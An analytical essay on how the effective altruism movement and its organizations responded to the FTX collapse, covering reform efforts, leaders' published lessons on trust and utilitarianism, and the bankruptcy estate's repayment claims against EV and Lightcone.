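Readers began to criticize the project well before it produced anything. In a comment on *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations* (2023), Lilly objected that Wise belonged to the community health team, which might itself need reform. A law firm was then examining how that team had handled complaints about a trustee's conduct. Lilly stressed that she was criticizing the arrangement, not Wise. She doubted that the group would seriously consider abolishing the team, and feared that the words "task force" would make people think someone was handling reform.

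Another commenter saw a pattern in projects connected with CEA in which someone appears to take responsibility for a problem, everyone else backs off, little happens, and the organization then says it was never responsible for the problem.

Wise agreed that she was the wrong person to evaluate her own team and said that others were doing so. She hoped that people outside the major organizations would start their own projects. Gooen said that no senior leaders had commissioned the work or were overseeing it, and that he was volunteering about five hours a week. He thought the authors' ties to large organizations both limited and helped the work. The authors changed "task force" to "project" in the name that June, and in November they called the original name a mistake.

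The reply addresses the complaint about the name better than the one about independence. Wise's interviews included people from outside the movement, but employees of CEA and Open Philanthropy still helped decide which proposals to pursue. But the published list does not seem designed to protect either employer, since it included an FTX investigation and a body to hear complaints about the leaders of EV and Open Philanthropy.

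The lack of authority was harder to overcome. A commenter on *Overview reflection projects on community reform* thought that CEA probably needed reform itself and that Open Philanthropy, by then almost the movement's only large funder, had "all the tools it needs" to bring about change. Wise and Gooen quoted an operations worker who suggested a gentle approach, in which a funder would approve a promising grant, recommend management advisers, and say that it would ask about progress when the grant came up for renewal. This would probably have persuaded more small charities than a forum post could, but it would also have given more influence to a funder they already depended on too much.

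It also would not have solved the problem of who examines the funders. In the comments on *Project on organizational reforms in EA*, Gooen wrote that no EA organization had really taken responsibility for investigating FTX as a donor. He described Open Philanthropy as "sort of a competitor" and said CEA had received a lot of FTX's money. He thought there had been enough warning signs that a long and serious investigation might have found something interesting. But he doubted that people with real authority were enthusiastic about such work, because many prominent longtermists were now preoccupied with AI.

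Gooen added that a similar disaster was unlikely to happen soon, so preventing one might not be urgent. The commenter he was answering replied that an organization can keep postponing important work because it isn't urgent until it is too late. The objection is sound because a charity has to check a donor before it depends on the money, when nothing seems urgent.

### Two public lists of mistakes

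For years, CEA and 80,000 Hours had each kept a public web page about their mistakes. Both pages have an entry on FTX, but the entries are very different.

Most entries in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Mistakes we've made* explain how CEA fell short and what it did afterwards, even for matters as small as an admissions inbox that nobody checked for 36 days. The FTX entry describes the harm to customers, says the collapse led CEA to reflect on its principles, and repeats Mintz's published finding. It identifies no error by CEA and no changed rule. Another entry says the board gave CEA's leaders too little oversight between 2016 and 2019. It does not mention Bankman-Fried, who sat on the board of CEA's American charity during those years.

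The page does record one change connected with the aftermath. CEA moved posts about the movement itself off the front page of its forum and into their own section. These posts had been multiplying since April 2022, and arguments after FTX's collapse made the problem acute. In early 2023, downvotes doubled and users complained about the quality of discussion. After the move, CEA reported that downvotes had returned to normal. The change may well have improved the forum, but it also made criticism of the movement's institutions, including CEA, less prominent.

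80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* begins its entries for 2021 and 2022 with Bankman-Fried. The organization wrote that featuring him prominently was a mistake "we deeply regret". It removed most references to him but kept his profile and podcast interview online for the record. It also changed how it vets stories like his, but did not describe the new procedure. The change would have helped only if the person checking had spoken to people who had left Alameda, some of whom reportedly worked at 80,000 Hours.

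80,000 Hours (2023) published a list in May 2023 of changes it had made to its advice because of FTX. It now used Bankman-Fried as a negative example of earning to give and was more skeptical of very ambitious versions of that path. It told readers to limit possible harm before pursuing large gains, and not to do things that seem very wrong by ordinary standards for the sake of a greater good. It also replaced some talk of doing "the most good" with talk of doing more good, or of doing good as one important aim among several. Staff disagreed on details but generally thought it plausible that Bankman-Fried's "naive maximising" had contributed to the decisions behind the collapse.

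These changes come closer to double-loop learning than most of EV's reforms, because 80,000 Hours reconsidered the goals it encouraged people to pursue. But it stood by the "vast majority" of its advice and only slightly reduced its emphasis on joining the EA community. It is also unclear whether milder wording would restrain someone as confident as Bankman-Fried. The advice seems more likely to help readers who are unsure whether a good cause can excuse dishonesty, and their colleagues, who may feel more entitled to object.

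80,000 Hours removed founding a new organization from its priority career paths, more in response to lost money than to misconduct. It made the change partly because funding had become scarcer and partly because so many people had recently founded organizations.

80,000 Hours stopped updating its page in early 2023 and CEA stopped in January 2024, so the pages don't include any later lessons. 80,000 Hours says it continues to learn from its mistakes internally and refers readers to its organizational reviews. In its summary of the review for 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) mentioned FTX only to explain why it had gone so long without a permanent chief executive. It has since switched to shorter updates every six months.

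### Funders, charities and AI safety groups

It is hard to tell from public sources what organizations other than EV changed. EV did not publish a full account of its reforms until October 2024, so anyone who had judged it by its public statements a year earlier would have missed much of what it had done. The reform project also sent some of its advice privately. Two large organizations received suggestions about their boards, but both were already reviewing the matter, so even if they later made changes, outsiders could not tell whether the advice had made a difference.

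By the time Wise and Gooen published their list, Open Philanthropy had added a way to report concerns through EthicsPoint, a commercial misconduct hotline. Wise and Gooen did not say that FTX was the reason. Wise's guidance recommended contacting Open Philanthropy about problems at organizations it funds. This would not have covered a complaint about Bankman-Fried, who was another donor, although a worried employee at a charity he supported could have sent one.

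Publishing a conflict-of-interest policy is one of the easier recommendations to check. *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public* criticized EA Funds for repeatedly mentioning its policy without linking to it, and Rethink Priorities for supplying its own only on request. Rethink Priorities then shared its policy in the comments, and by July 2023 Wise could list a policy from EA Funds among her examples. This is progress in openness, but Wise's advice came too late to have caused it, and the known prompt was pressure from forum users.

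Some of EV's experience spread when its projects left. A commenter on Robinson's account of EV's reforms credited EV's team with helping Giving What We Can set up sound governance and operations from its first day as an independent organization. 80,000 Hours got its own boards, in line with the reform project's emphasis on clear responsibility, but it followed the advice about overlapping roles less closely. According to the list 80,000 Hours published in May 2025, its main board included a CEA executive who had also served on EV's board and an Open Philanthropy employee who had once managed 80,000 Hours' advising team. Other members came from the British government's AI Security Institute and the Forecasting Research Institute. These people know the work well, but some of them might have to step aside in a dispute involving CEA or Open Philanthropy.

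There is less evidence about independent AI safety groups. Wise's guidance did not cover whistleblowing about dangerous practices at AI companies and referred readers to a researcher working on the subject. The AI Whistleblower Initiative has since advertised, beneath the guidance, both its support for people with such concerns and a collection of cases from AI and technology companies. The initiative did not present this work as a response to FTX.

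## Lessons drawn by leading figures, and trust among members

While organizations were revising their rules, several of the movement's best-known figures published what they had learned from FTX. Most agreed that they had trusted Bankman-Fried too easily, but they disagreed about whether to judge people's character more carefully, rely more on boards and other checks, or change how the movement talks about doing good.

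### Trusting people who share the cause

MacAskill's main lesson in *Personal reflections on FTX* is to reject "EA exceptionalism". Unless he has evidence otherwise, he now assumes that effective altruists are about average for their demographic group on any trait unrelated to EA, including how likely they are to commit crimes. He blames a halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone who is good in one way is good in others. Bankman-Fried was a vegan who worked constantly and promised to give away 99% of his wealth, so people assumed he was honest too. A successful cryptocurrency investor outside the movement called him "a god" when MacAskill asked about him before advising the Future Fund.

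Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, adopted a similar rule in a list of lessons he mostly wrote in January 2023. He still thought the typical effective altruist was more trustworthy than average, but he also thought a significant minority were more likely than average to deceive people and were hard to identify. He therefore decided to act as if members were no more trustworthy than anyone else, and as if more than 1% of them were dangerous, meaning ambitious and capable but reckless, deceptive or self-deluded.

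Todd's rule stands even if, as one reader objected, effective altruists admit mistakes and weak arguments far more readily than most people do, because the risk of a huge fraud depends on the worst few members. In a group of 1,000 people, the worst 1% is ten people, and one of them might run a company.

In *A personal reflection on SBF* (So8res, 2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined a mistake in his own reasoning. He recalled that in late 2020 a friend who had fallen out with Bankman-Fried at Alameda asked him whether it would be good if Bankman-Fried became very successful, and he guessed that it would. He had mistaken the question for one about whether Bankman-Fried secretly wanted power for himself. He weighed his friends' complaints against signs of real altruism and ended up unsure. He missed the explanation that fitted all the evidence, which was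 that Bankman-Fried meant well and would do a lot of harm along the way.

Soares compared this to having strong evidence that Mars is in the east and nearly as strong evidence that it is in the west. The sensible response is to ask whether Mars moves, not to conclude that it is probably in the east. This is one of the most practical lessons anyone drew from FTX, because charities often hear both that a donor is generous and that former colleagues distrust him. Applying it would not have exposed the theft, though. A few days before the bankruptcy, a trader asked Soares whether Bankman-Fried had taken customers' money, and Soares said he would be quite surprised.

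Soares also regretted staying friendly with a man who had hurt his friends, and resolved to ask more questions next time. He did not think those friends should have warned people more forcefully. One of them remembered warning people in the movement and being told, in effect, that if sociopaths were going to hold power, they might as well be EA sociopaths.

### Character or governance

On Clearer Thinking, MacAskill argued that checks on powerful people do more to prevent misconduct than judging their character. He relied on *Why They Do It*, a study of white-collar criminals by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School. Many of the criminals were widely admired until they were caught, and Bernard Madoff had chaired the Nasdaq stock exchange. They seldom weighed the costs and benefits of their crimes, and often did not think of their actions as fraud. MacAskill had heard misgivings about Bankman-Fried,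 but none about the three colleagues who pleaded guilty. Everyone who had described one of them, Nishad Singh, to MacAskill had called Singh kind, thoughtful and honest.

Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, thought character and incentives multiply each other's effects. Some people would not steal even if starving, and others steal without needing to. He suggested that a founder with certain traits might be five or ten times as likely as others to commit a major fraud. MacAskill said that was probably right, but doubted anyone could measure the traits well enough to use them. David Althaus, in a comment on *What should the EA community learn from the FTX SBF disaster*, thought MacAskill had set up a false choice, because failing to notice that one's actions are wrong is itself a sign of bad character.

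Althaus is right about the theory, because Soltes's cases show only that a good reputation is weak evidence of good character, not that character doesn't matter. But MacAskill's practical advice still holds, because a charity can find out in an afternoon whether a company has a board and a chief financial officer, while the charity's staff may know a founder for years without learning how he behaves when he is about to lose everything.

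Ord (2023) gave character a larger role in *Reflecting on the Last Year*, the talk that opened the movement's San Francisco Bay Area conference that February. He treated character as a number that multiplies the effect of someone's work, perhaps ranging from −5 to +5, with 1 as the typical value. A project that would do 100 units of good under a typical leader would do 200 under a leader who scored 2, and 100 units of harm under one who scored −1. The larger the project, the more the leader's character matters. Ord advised people not to vouch for anyone whose character they doubted. In a June 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested that most people fall between −1 and +1.

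The numbers are illustrative, and the model does not help identify the people with negative scores. One commenter on the talk pointed out that society does not try to stop crime just by encouraging good character. The commenter added that the movement's leaders had already received plenty of evidence about Bankman-Fried's character, and that this had not prevented the disaster. Ord had said that he was also excited about reforms to governance and funding, but had chosen to discuss character because he knew the subject well and every member could work on it.

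Todd decided to take small worries about someone's character more seriously, because they are often signs of something worse. But he had also become less confident that anyone could judge character well, so he wanted to avoid plans that work only if the people in charge are unusually virtuous. He suggested that EA organizations might refuse donations from companies without adequate governance. That rule would have excluded FTX, which had no functioning board, even if nobody had suspected a crime, but it would also exclude many honest young companies.

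### One donor, one spokesman

According to Ord, Bankman-Fried's arrival roughly doubled the money donors had committed to the movement. When EA jobs paid badly, people could assume their colleagues cared about the work, but by 2022 they could no longer be sure. Large prizes for blog posts tempted people to switch to whatever subject had a prize. Ord was especially worried about political donations, because the movement had spent ten years avoiding party politics and a single donor could undo that without asking anyone. Bankman-Fried had also become the most famous person in EA, although his views were much more radical than those of most members.

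The obvious lesson is to rely on more donors and more spokespeople. Todd had believed this before FTX and doubted it would be easy. He estimated that one billionaire can give as much as 5,000 Google software engineers who each donate 30% of their income, more people than the whole movement had. He also knew of several attempts to find more spokespeople, but the candidates had decided they did not want the role. After FTX, he became more skeptical of encouraging people to aim for a billion dollars, and of any strategy that depends on a few people in powerful positions, such as those at AI companies, making the right decision at a crucial moment.

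In November 2022, MacAskill was a trustee of EV, an adviser to the Future Fund and the movement's best-known advocate. His positions at EV and the fund kept him from defending the movement or helping its members understand what had happened. The lesson he drew in *Personal reflections on FTX* was that he should have started building a larger EV board as early as 2017 or 2018 and then stepped down from it.

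MacAskill therefore wants people and organizations to have more clearly separate roles. But he has also come to think CEA should take responsibility for managing the movement, because otherwise nobody will do the work that benefits everyone. A commenter agreed, and said that if CEA did not want the job, it should change its name, because otherwise people would keep waiting for it to act while it could say it had never been in charge.

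### Does maximizing the good invite rule-breaking?

Effective altruists often compare options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Bankman-Fried took this to an extreme. Greenberg recalled on Clearer Thinking that Bankman-Fried had told an interviewer he would gamble the whole world if the expected value was slightly positive. Suppose a bet has a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Each bet multiplies the expected value by 1.02, so ten in a row raise it by about 22%. But the chance that the world survives all ten is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Todd knew nobody else in the movement who would happily take such bets.

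Utilitarianism, the moral theory Bankman-Fried grew up with, holds that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. A "naive" utilitarian calculates the consequences of every act and breaks any rule when doing so seems to produce more wellbeing. Utilitarian philosophers have warned against this for two centuries, because people calculate badly and usually in their own favor.

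In *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill wrote that a "clear-thinking EA should strongly oppose" the idea that ends justify means, and pointed to warnings that he, Ord and Karnofsky had published before the collapse. He had once thought the risk of people misusing EA ideas was "speculative and unlikely", but now thought he had probably been wrong. By April 2024 he also accepted some blame for how he had presented EA, because he had treated its confusion with naive utilitarianism as other people's mistake and answered it as an afterthought. He planned to present doing good as one part of morality, alongside ordinary prohibitions on lying and stealing.

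The most detailed early argument came from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher and a committed utilitarian. Writing on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, Hubinger (2022), in *We must be very clear*, argued that fraud is unacceptable even for someone who cares only about consequences:

- People deceive themselves, so a fraud that seems beneficial to the person committing it probably is not.
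- If many people can each act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits will act for everybody. This is called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten founders each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a fraud is worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them commits it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.
- People who can credibly promise never to commit fraud are easier to trust and work with, and the promise is worthless if they would break it for a large enough gain.

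Karnofsky later listed the post among several statements whose general sentiments he shared. In September 2022 he had argued that it is dangerous to maximize something nobody can define or measure well, and had urged moderation. Ord illustrated the danger in his talk with a choice between saving one life, 99 lives or 100 lives. The important difference is between one and 99, but a strict maximizer treats 99 as a failure and will sacrifice almost anything to save the last life, including things that his theory wrongly leaves out.

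One forum member thought Hubinger's rule was too absolute. Someone might commit fraud because a criminal had threatened to murder their family, the member argued, and a movement devoted to ethics should be able to consider whether that was justified. The objection is philosophically fair, but a rule against fraud has to work for people under pressure, who can easily persuade themselves that their case is an exception.

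A stronger objection is that all of Hubinger's arguments rest on consequences. Someone who believes that his money could prevent human extinction may think this is worth ruining his reputation for. He may also believe that nobody will catch him, in which case he loses nothing by breaking the promise. Todd wrote that a focus on consequences removes the bright lines around norms, because people can question any norm and a small violation never seems very bad. He proposed instead the simple rule of never doing something that seems clearly wrong by common sense, even if it might do a lot of good. MacAskill reaches nearly the same rule from moral uncertainty. He argues that nobody should be sure that utilitarianism is true, so even someone who finds it convincing should respect the prohibitions of other moral views.

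Common sense has been wrong about moral questions. Ord pointed out that early utilitarians defended women's rights, animal protection and the decriminalization of homosexuality long before most people did. But they did so mainly by arguing in public, where others could answer them, while Bankman-Fried hid what he was doing from the people whose money was at risk. A rule against secretly taking other people's money would not have hindered any of those reforms.

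MacAskill compared his own standard to obeying a speed limit. If the limit is 30 miles an hour and nearly everyone drives at 35, effective altruists should now drive at 30, because onlookers trust them less. A commenter on *Personal reflections on FTX* replied that most members had been driving at 35 without hurting anyone, while Bankman-Fried had been driving at 60 and people who saw it did not stop him. The commenter wanted members to be stricter with reckless colleagues, and feared that extra caution from everyone else would mostly slow down useful work. The reply is more relevant to FTX because it concerns how people handled the complaints from Alameda.

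Todd also wanted the movement to be less welcoming to people who are proud and enthusiastic utilitarians. Some readers who fit that description objected. Another reader defended him by citing research that links psychopathic traits with utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. If 2% of people are psychopaths and they are twice as likely as others to be utilitarians, about 4% of utilitarians are psychopaths, and the other 96% of the people Todd would discourage are not. One reader replied that psychopathic utilitarians might never join a utilitarian community, and that years of knowing its members were better evidence.

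### Did the philosophy cause the fraud?

In February 2023 Ord said it increasingly seemed that Bankman-Fried was a naive utilitarian. By June he was less sure, and told 80,000 Hours that the simplest explanation might be pride, shame and error. He thought people may be too quick to connect an unusual philosophy with an unusual crime. MacAskill had half expected a spreadsheet setting out the costs and benefits of fraud to emerge at the trial, but none did. He also noted that the fraud was a terrible bet by any moral theory. Years earlier, Bankman-Fried had commented on a Facebook post sharing an essay which argued that people should not let ends justify means. He said this was obvious.

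The argument that the fraud was a terrible bet is weaker than it looks, because Bankman-Fried may have expected to replace the money before anybody noticed. If so, he was still calculating consequences, but with foolish numbers, which is the kind of mistake that philosophers warned about. Caroline Ellison testified at the trial that he had rejected rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" and thought that only maximizing utility mattered. Her testimony suggests that his philosophy made it easier to justify the fraud. It does not show that he would have behaved better with another philosophy, since people who have never heard of utilitarianism also steal from their customers.

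Bankman-Fried was a utilitarian before he encountered EA. Ord added that Bankman-Fried did not need longtermism to want unlimited money, because he already cared about factory farming, which could absorb enormous sums. But Ord did not think this cleared the movement, because effective altruists encouraged ambitions that most people would have met with blank stares, and their good opinion helped Bankman-Fried's reputation.

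An anonymous forum user tried to trace such indirect contributions in November 2022 but did not publish a stage-by-stage review of the public history until April 2024. The user thought the main cause was that nobody properly regulated cryptocurrency exchanges. Encouraging a student to earn to give had put him on the path to finance, but he was a gifted mathematician who might have gone into finance anyway. The only change the user recommended at that stage was an explicit warning never to commit a crime.

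The user was more critical of the FTX Foundation, because its generosity made FTX look trustworthy. The investment firm Sequoia published a profile that presented ethical behavior as the company's competitive advantage and called Bankman-Fried an "ethical maximalist". Some customers and investors may have trusted FTX more as a result. The user called this "reputation laundering", but warned against exaggerating it, since most investors and customers mainly wanted to make money. That seems right. The movement's praise probably helped FTX grow, but nobody has shown by how much.

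A commenter on *Personal reflections on FTX* went further, arguing that the movement had contributed people, money and ideology. The commenter estimated that effective altruists had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds in history while running fewer than 0.1% of startups. If they ran 0.1% of startups and the list contains ten frauds, the probability that they would have committed at least one by chance is about 1%. But the calculation rests on a single case, and a movement that urges talented people to get very rich will run more than its share of companies large enough for a historic fraud. Outsiders also notice only the communities that produce such a fraud, out of the hundreds that could have.

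### How much should one scandal change anyone's mind?

Scott Alexander, a blogger in the movement, argues in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024) that people usually learn far too much from a single disaster. He says they should estimate in advance how often such disasters happen, and change the estimate only a little when one does. In one example, he starts with a 21% chance per decade that a laboratory leak will cause a pandemic, and proof that a leak had caused one would raise his estimate only to 27.5%. He concludes that anyone who would ban dangerous research at 27.5% should probably ban it at 21% too.

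Scott Alexander thinks effective altruists overreacted to FTX. In his account, they learned to denounce a deceptive chief executive early, to insist on strong boards and to say nothing until a lawyer approves. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which included people with ties to the movement, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. He returned within days, and an outside review later found that his conduct had not required his removal. Alexander says people then learned not to accuse a chief executive without proof, to be wary of strong boards and to tell their side of the story immediately. He thinks good judgment comes from studying many cases, and that anyone who reacts fully to each one will swing from one mistake to its opposite.

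Whether a small change is right depends on what someone believed beforehand. The table uses invented numbers for two people. Each considers two possible values for the chance that a prominent effective altruist will commit a huge fraud in a given decade.

| | Someone who expected trouble | Someone who thought it nearly impossible |
|---|---|---|
| The two possible values | 30% or 10% | 10% or 0.1% |
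| Belief in the higher value before the fraud | 50% | 5% |
| Overall chance before the fraud | 20% | 0.6% |
| Belief in the higher value after the fraud | 75% | 84% |
| Overall chance for the next decade | 25% | 8.4% |

The fourth row follows from Bayes' theorem. For the second person, the prior probability of the higher value times the chance of fraud under it is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005. For the lower value, the product is 0.95 × 0.001, or 0.00095. The probability of the higher value therefore rises to 0.005 / 0.00595, or 84%. The first person's estimate of the chance of fraud rises by a quarter, and the second person's becomes about 14 times as high.

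MacAskill had thought the danger was speculative, and Todd had assumed that members were unusually trustworthy, so both were right to change their minds a lot. Alexander allows for this, since his exceptions include events that people had thought almost impossible and events that reveal a deeper flaw in their assumptions. He also accepts that a scandal can help people who already wanted reform to act together.

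Alexander's argument is more damaging to the organizations. A charity should have kept a reserve in case it lost a donor, whether the risk of fraud was 20% or 25%, so the case for EV's new financial rules does not depend on anyone's estimate of that risk.

Todd had concluded from FTX's apparent success that organizations should move faster and be more ambitious. After the collapse he abandoned that conclusion and said that one company's success had probably never been enough to justify it.

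### Getting more out of one event

March, Sproull and Tamuz, who studied how organizations learn from rare events, were more hopeful than Alexander. FTX is only one case for estimating how often frauds happen, but it includes dozens of separate decisions that can show how charities handle bad news. The three scholars advised organizations to examine a rare event in detail, compare how different people interpret it, and study what almost happened as well as what did. Airlines learn from near misses because they have many more of them than crashes.

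Soares did something similar with his own memories. In a reply to a reader, he described a gambler who bets on 32, sees the ball land on 23, and says he should have bet on 23. A wiser gambler notices that roulette loses money on average. The wisest also looks for moments when he could have noticed his mistake, such as when he felt guilty about sneaking out of the house. Soares thought many effective altruists were responding to FTX like the first gambler, because they wished they had guessed the result but hadn't found a mistake they could avoid next time.

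MacAskill repeated a story from Soltes's book about the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who has said that he almost adopted a payment scheme of a kind that sent other people to prison, until a good lawyer advised him against it. The story suggests that access to someone who can say no may matter as much as good intentions. But it is only one case, and people should test any lesson on cases that did not inspire it. One test of the claim that a functioning board prevents fraud, for example, is how often companies with one commit fraud anyway, as Enron did.

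In *My takes on the FTX situation will (mostly) be cold, not hot* (2022), posted a week after the bankruptcy, Karnofsky wrote that he wanted a good public discussion of what had gone wrong but did not want to rush it. Waiting gave people time to learn the facts, but it also allowed leaders' interest to fade. By the following spring, a reader of *Holden Karnofsky’s recent comments on FTX* was asking other leaders to join the discussion and say more concretely what should change.

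### What happened to trust

Rethink Priorities surveyed members of the movement in December 2022, a month after the collapse. Their satisfaction with the community had fallen slightly but was still positive on average. About half said the crisis had made them concerned about the movement's central organizations, their leaders or the community's norms. More than 30% had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders, though most still trusted its organizations. People who had already left in disgust were less likely to answer, so the true loss of trust was probably larger.

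These results are easier to connect with FTX than later ones, because the survey asked about it directly and came before the scandals of early 2023. In January 2023 the philosopher Nick Bostrom apologized for a racist email he had written in the 1990s, and in February TIME reported allegations of sexual harassment in the movement. The OpenAI dispute followed in November. A member who lost faith during 2023 might have been reacting to any or all of these events.

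Some members were angrier about the leaders' response than about their failure to foresee the fraud. *I'm less approving of the EA community now*, published under a pseudonym, argues that MacAskill's first statement played down the event and distanced him from Bankman-Fried, and that this was not credible from someone who had recommended Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk. On this view, franker statements in November 2022 might have preserved some of the trust that leaders lost.

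If MacAskill and Todd are right that members used to trust each other too readily, some of the decline in trust corrected a mistake. It would be more worrying if members had stopped trusting people who had earned it, or had become afraid to work together, but a general question about trust doesn't distinguish between these reactions.

The effect on public opinion was probably smaller than members feared. Earlier in 2022, Rethink Priorities had found that only a few percent of American adults knew what effective altruism was, so most people had no opinion of it to change. Todd expected more damage among journalists and intellectuals, who had heard of it and would influence what others thought later.

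Attendance and membership figures are a poor measure of trust after FTX, because the collapse also removed money that had paid for conferences, student groups and staff. Todd thought donors should perhaps stop funding half or more of the community-building projects they had supported in 2022. Cuts that large would reduce participation even if trust in the movement had not fallen.

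## Repayment claims against charities and AI safety groups

When FTX collapsed, charities lost grants that the Future Fund had promised them. Lawyers for FTX's bankruptcy estate then asked many of them to return grants they had already received and often spent. An estate can make these demands, known as clawbacks, even if the charity did nothing wrong.

### How a bankruptcy estate recovers a gift

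If a shopkeeper owes $100,000 and gives his last $20,000 to a food bank, he is in effect donating his creditors' money. American law calls this a fraudulent transfer. If he goes bankrupt, his bankruptcy estate can undo the gift if he intended to hinder, delay or defraud his creditors, or if he was insolvent and got much less than the money's worth in return, even if he meant no harm. Federal bankruptcy law covers gifts made up to two years before the bankruptcy, and the estate can also use state laws, which usually go back four years. Once the bankruptcy begins, the estate generally has two years to sue.

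Someone who took the money in good faith can keep it to the extent that they gave the debtor something of value in exchange. A caterer who fed FTX's staff at a fair price would have a strong defense. A charity that spent $500,000 on honest research has a weak one, however good the research, because FTX got nothing it could use to pay its creditors.

A case against the Goodly Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI, suggests that good faith offers charities little protection from repayment claims. The FTX Recovery Trust, which took over the estate's claims, wants back $685,000 that Goodly received in March and October 2022. Goodly asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the money came from the FTX Foundation, which was not one of the bankrupt companies. The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*,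 issued by Judge Karen Owens in February 2026, let the fraudulent-transfer claims go ahead. The trust alleges that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues controlled the foundation, funded it mainly with customers' deposits, and passed each payment through it to Goodly on the same day. Owens also accepted that donations could have furthered the fraud by improving Bankman-Fried's reputation, which encouraged people to invest. A judge must assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so Goodly may still win.

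Owens dismissed a separate claim for unjust enrichment because the trust had not alleged that Goodly knew of the fraud or did anything else wrong. The lack of such an allegation did not defeat the claims that depended on whose money it was and why FTX gave it away.

The people who run a charity have more protection from repayment claims than the charity itself. In its *Memorandum Order* on another FTX case, the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware dismissed fraudulent-transfer claims against the owner of a company in which Alameda had invested $11.5 million. Controlling the company did not by itself make him liable, and the trust had not shown that he personally gained from the payment. By the same reasoning, a charity's director would not have to repay a grant just because she decided how to spend it.

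People who received FTX's money second-hand may also be safer. Suppose FTX gave a charity $1 million, and the charity paid a researcher $50,000 of it for six months' work. She can keep her pay if she acted in good faith and did not know that the estate could undo the original gift. Her work counts as value even though she did it for the charity. The estate can also collect each sum only once, so it cannot recover the $50,000 from her if the charity repays in full.

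### What EV paid

Effective Ventures said it repaid $26,786,503, the same amount FTX had given it in 2022. The Charity Commission's figure of $4,246,503, which puzzled Oliver Habryka, covers only EV UK. The remaining $22.54 million is EV US's share, which is consistent with the US settlement that FTX asked a judge to approve in November 2023. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reported that settlement as more than $22.5 million.

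Commenters on Habryka's post about the settlement summarized the court filing. About $2.5 million of the American money was for the Atlas Fellowship, a program for talented teenagers, and about $750,000 each was for Giving What We Can and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small AI safety grants. The remaining $18.5 million or so was mostly for CEA and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors.

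EV US had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, which the estate agreed not to pursue. EV US therefore returned about 89% of all the money covered by the settlement. One commenter thought EV US had much better defenses for the 2018 payments, because many were more than four years old when FTX went bankrupt and it was less clear that Alameda was insolvent in 2018. The commenter guessed that EV US had no workable defense for the 2022 payments and gave up that money in exchange for keeping the rest. EV US may also have thought that it could save money by fighting but that a court battle with the fraud's victims would look terrible.

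EV UK seems to have held enough FTX money to cover nearly all of its share, as it reported holding FTX funds worth about $4.2 million in November 2022. EV said the money for both charities' settlements came either from FTX or from donors who knew about and supported this use. It did not name the donors, though Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying. EV also promised that new donations would not go towards the settlement, which mattered to projects raising money that winter.

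The filing stated that people whom EV US had funded with FTX's money might have additional defenses, and that suing many of the smaller recipients would cost more than it recovered. A commenter could not tell whether the estate's lawyers believed in those defenses or had mentioned them only to persuade the judge to approve the deal.

### The lawsuit against Lightcone

Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka leads, runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety. Lightcone received around $4 million from FTX in 2022 and had spent or committed almost all of it when FTX failed. According to Habryka, Lightcone ran out of money in early 2023 and stayed in debt until about the third quarter. He asked its two biggest funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mainly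 Jaan Tallinn's money, gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing bills.

Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000, most of its assets and cash. Habryka wrote that the estate rejected this without a counteroffer. The estate sued on 13 May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The first defendant was the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), Lightcone's fiscal sponsor. Habryka wrote that the estate had sent all its communications to CFAR and did not distinguish CFAR from the projects within it.

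The estate claimed about $5 million. The extra $1 million was a deposit that FTX had paid on Lightcone's behalf for a property purchase. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy, and the company holding the deposit could not reach anyone at FTX to return it. Habryka said that Lightcone had never owned this money and had tried to put the estate in touch with the company. He also admitted that he ignored some of the estate's messages in 2023, as every lawyer he interviewed had advised, and said he now thinks this was a mistake.

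The case ended within months. In Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a November 2024 fundraising appeal, Habryka reported that Lightcone had settled for $1.7 million. He called this around half of what FTX had given, though it is about 43% of $4 million. Legal fees came to another 15%, or roughly $600,000. Lightcone paid $1 million more than it had first offered, and the dispute cost it about $1.7 million less than full repayment would have. The dispute also took most of Habryka's energy for a year.

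Lightcone may have gotten better terms than EV because it had little money for the estate to take, whereas EV had donors willing to cover the full amount. A stronger legal case probably wasn't the reason, since both had received gifts in 2022 and given FTX nothing in return.

Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent organization supplied the $1.7 million, partly as an advance on future grants. Tallinn expects to pay only half of what the fund recommends for Lightcone until he has withheld $1.29 million, which will take about $2.6 million in recommendations. Lightcone will therefore have less money for future work because of a repayment claim over work it finished in 2022.

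### Is the law fair to charities?

Habryka thinks bankruptcy law is "kind of broken" for nonprofits, and says judges who felt obliged to rule against nonprofits have called for change. A 1998 law protects many donations by individuals who later go bankrupt, and he suggested extending it to companies and foundations. A commenter replied that this would not have helped Lightcone, because the law does not protect gifts from donors who intended to defraud their creditors. The commenter also opposed letting estates recover only very recent gifts, since the owner of a failing company could then give its money to a favorite charity just before it fails.

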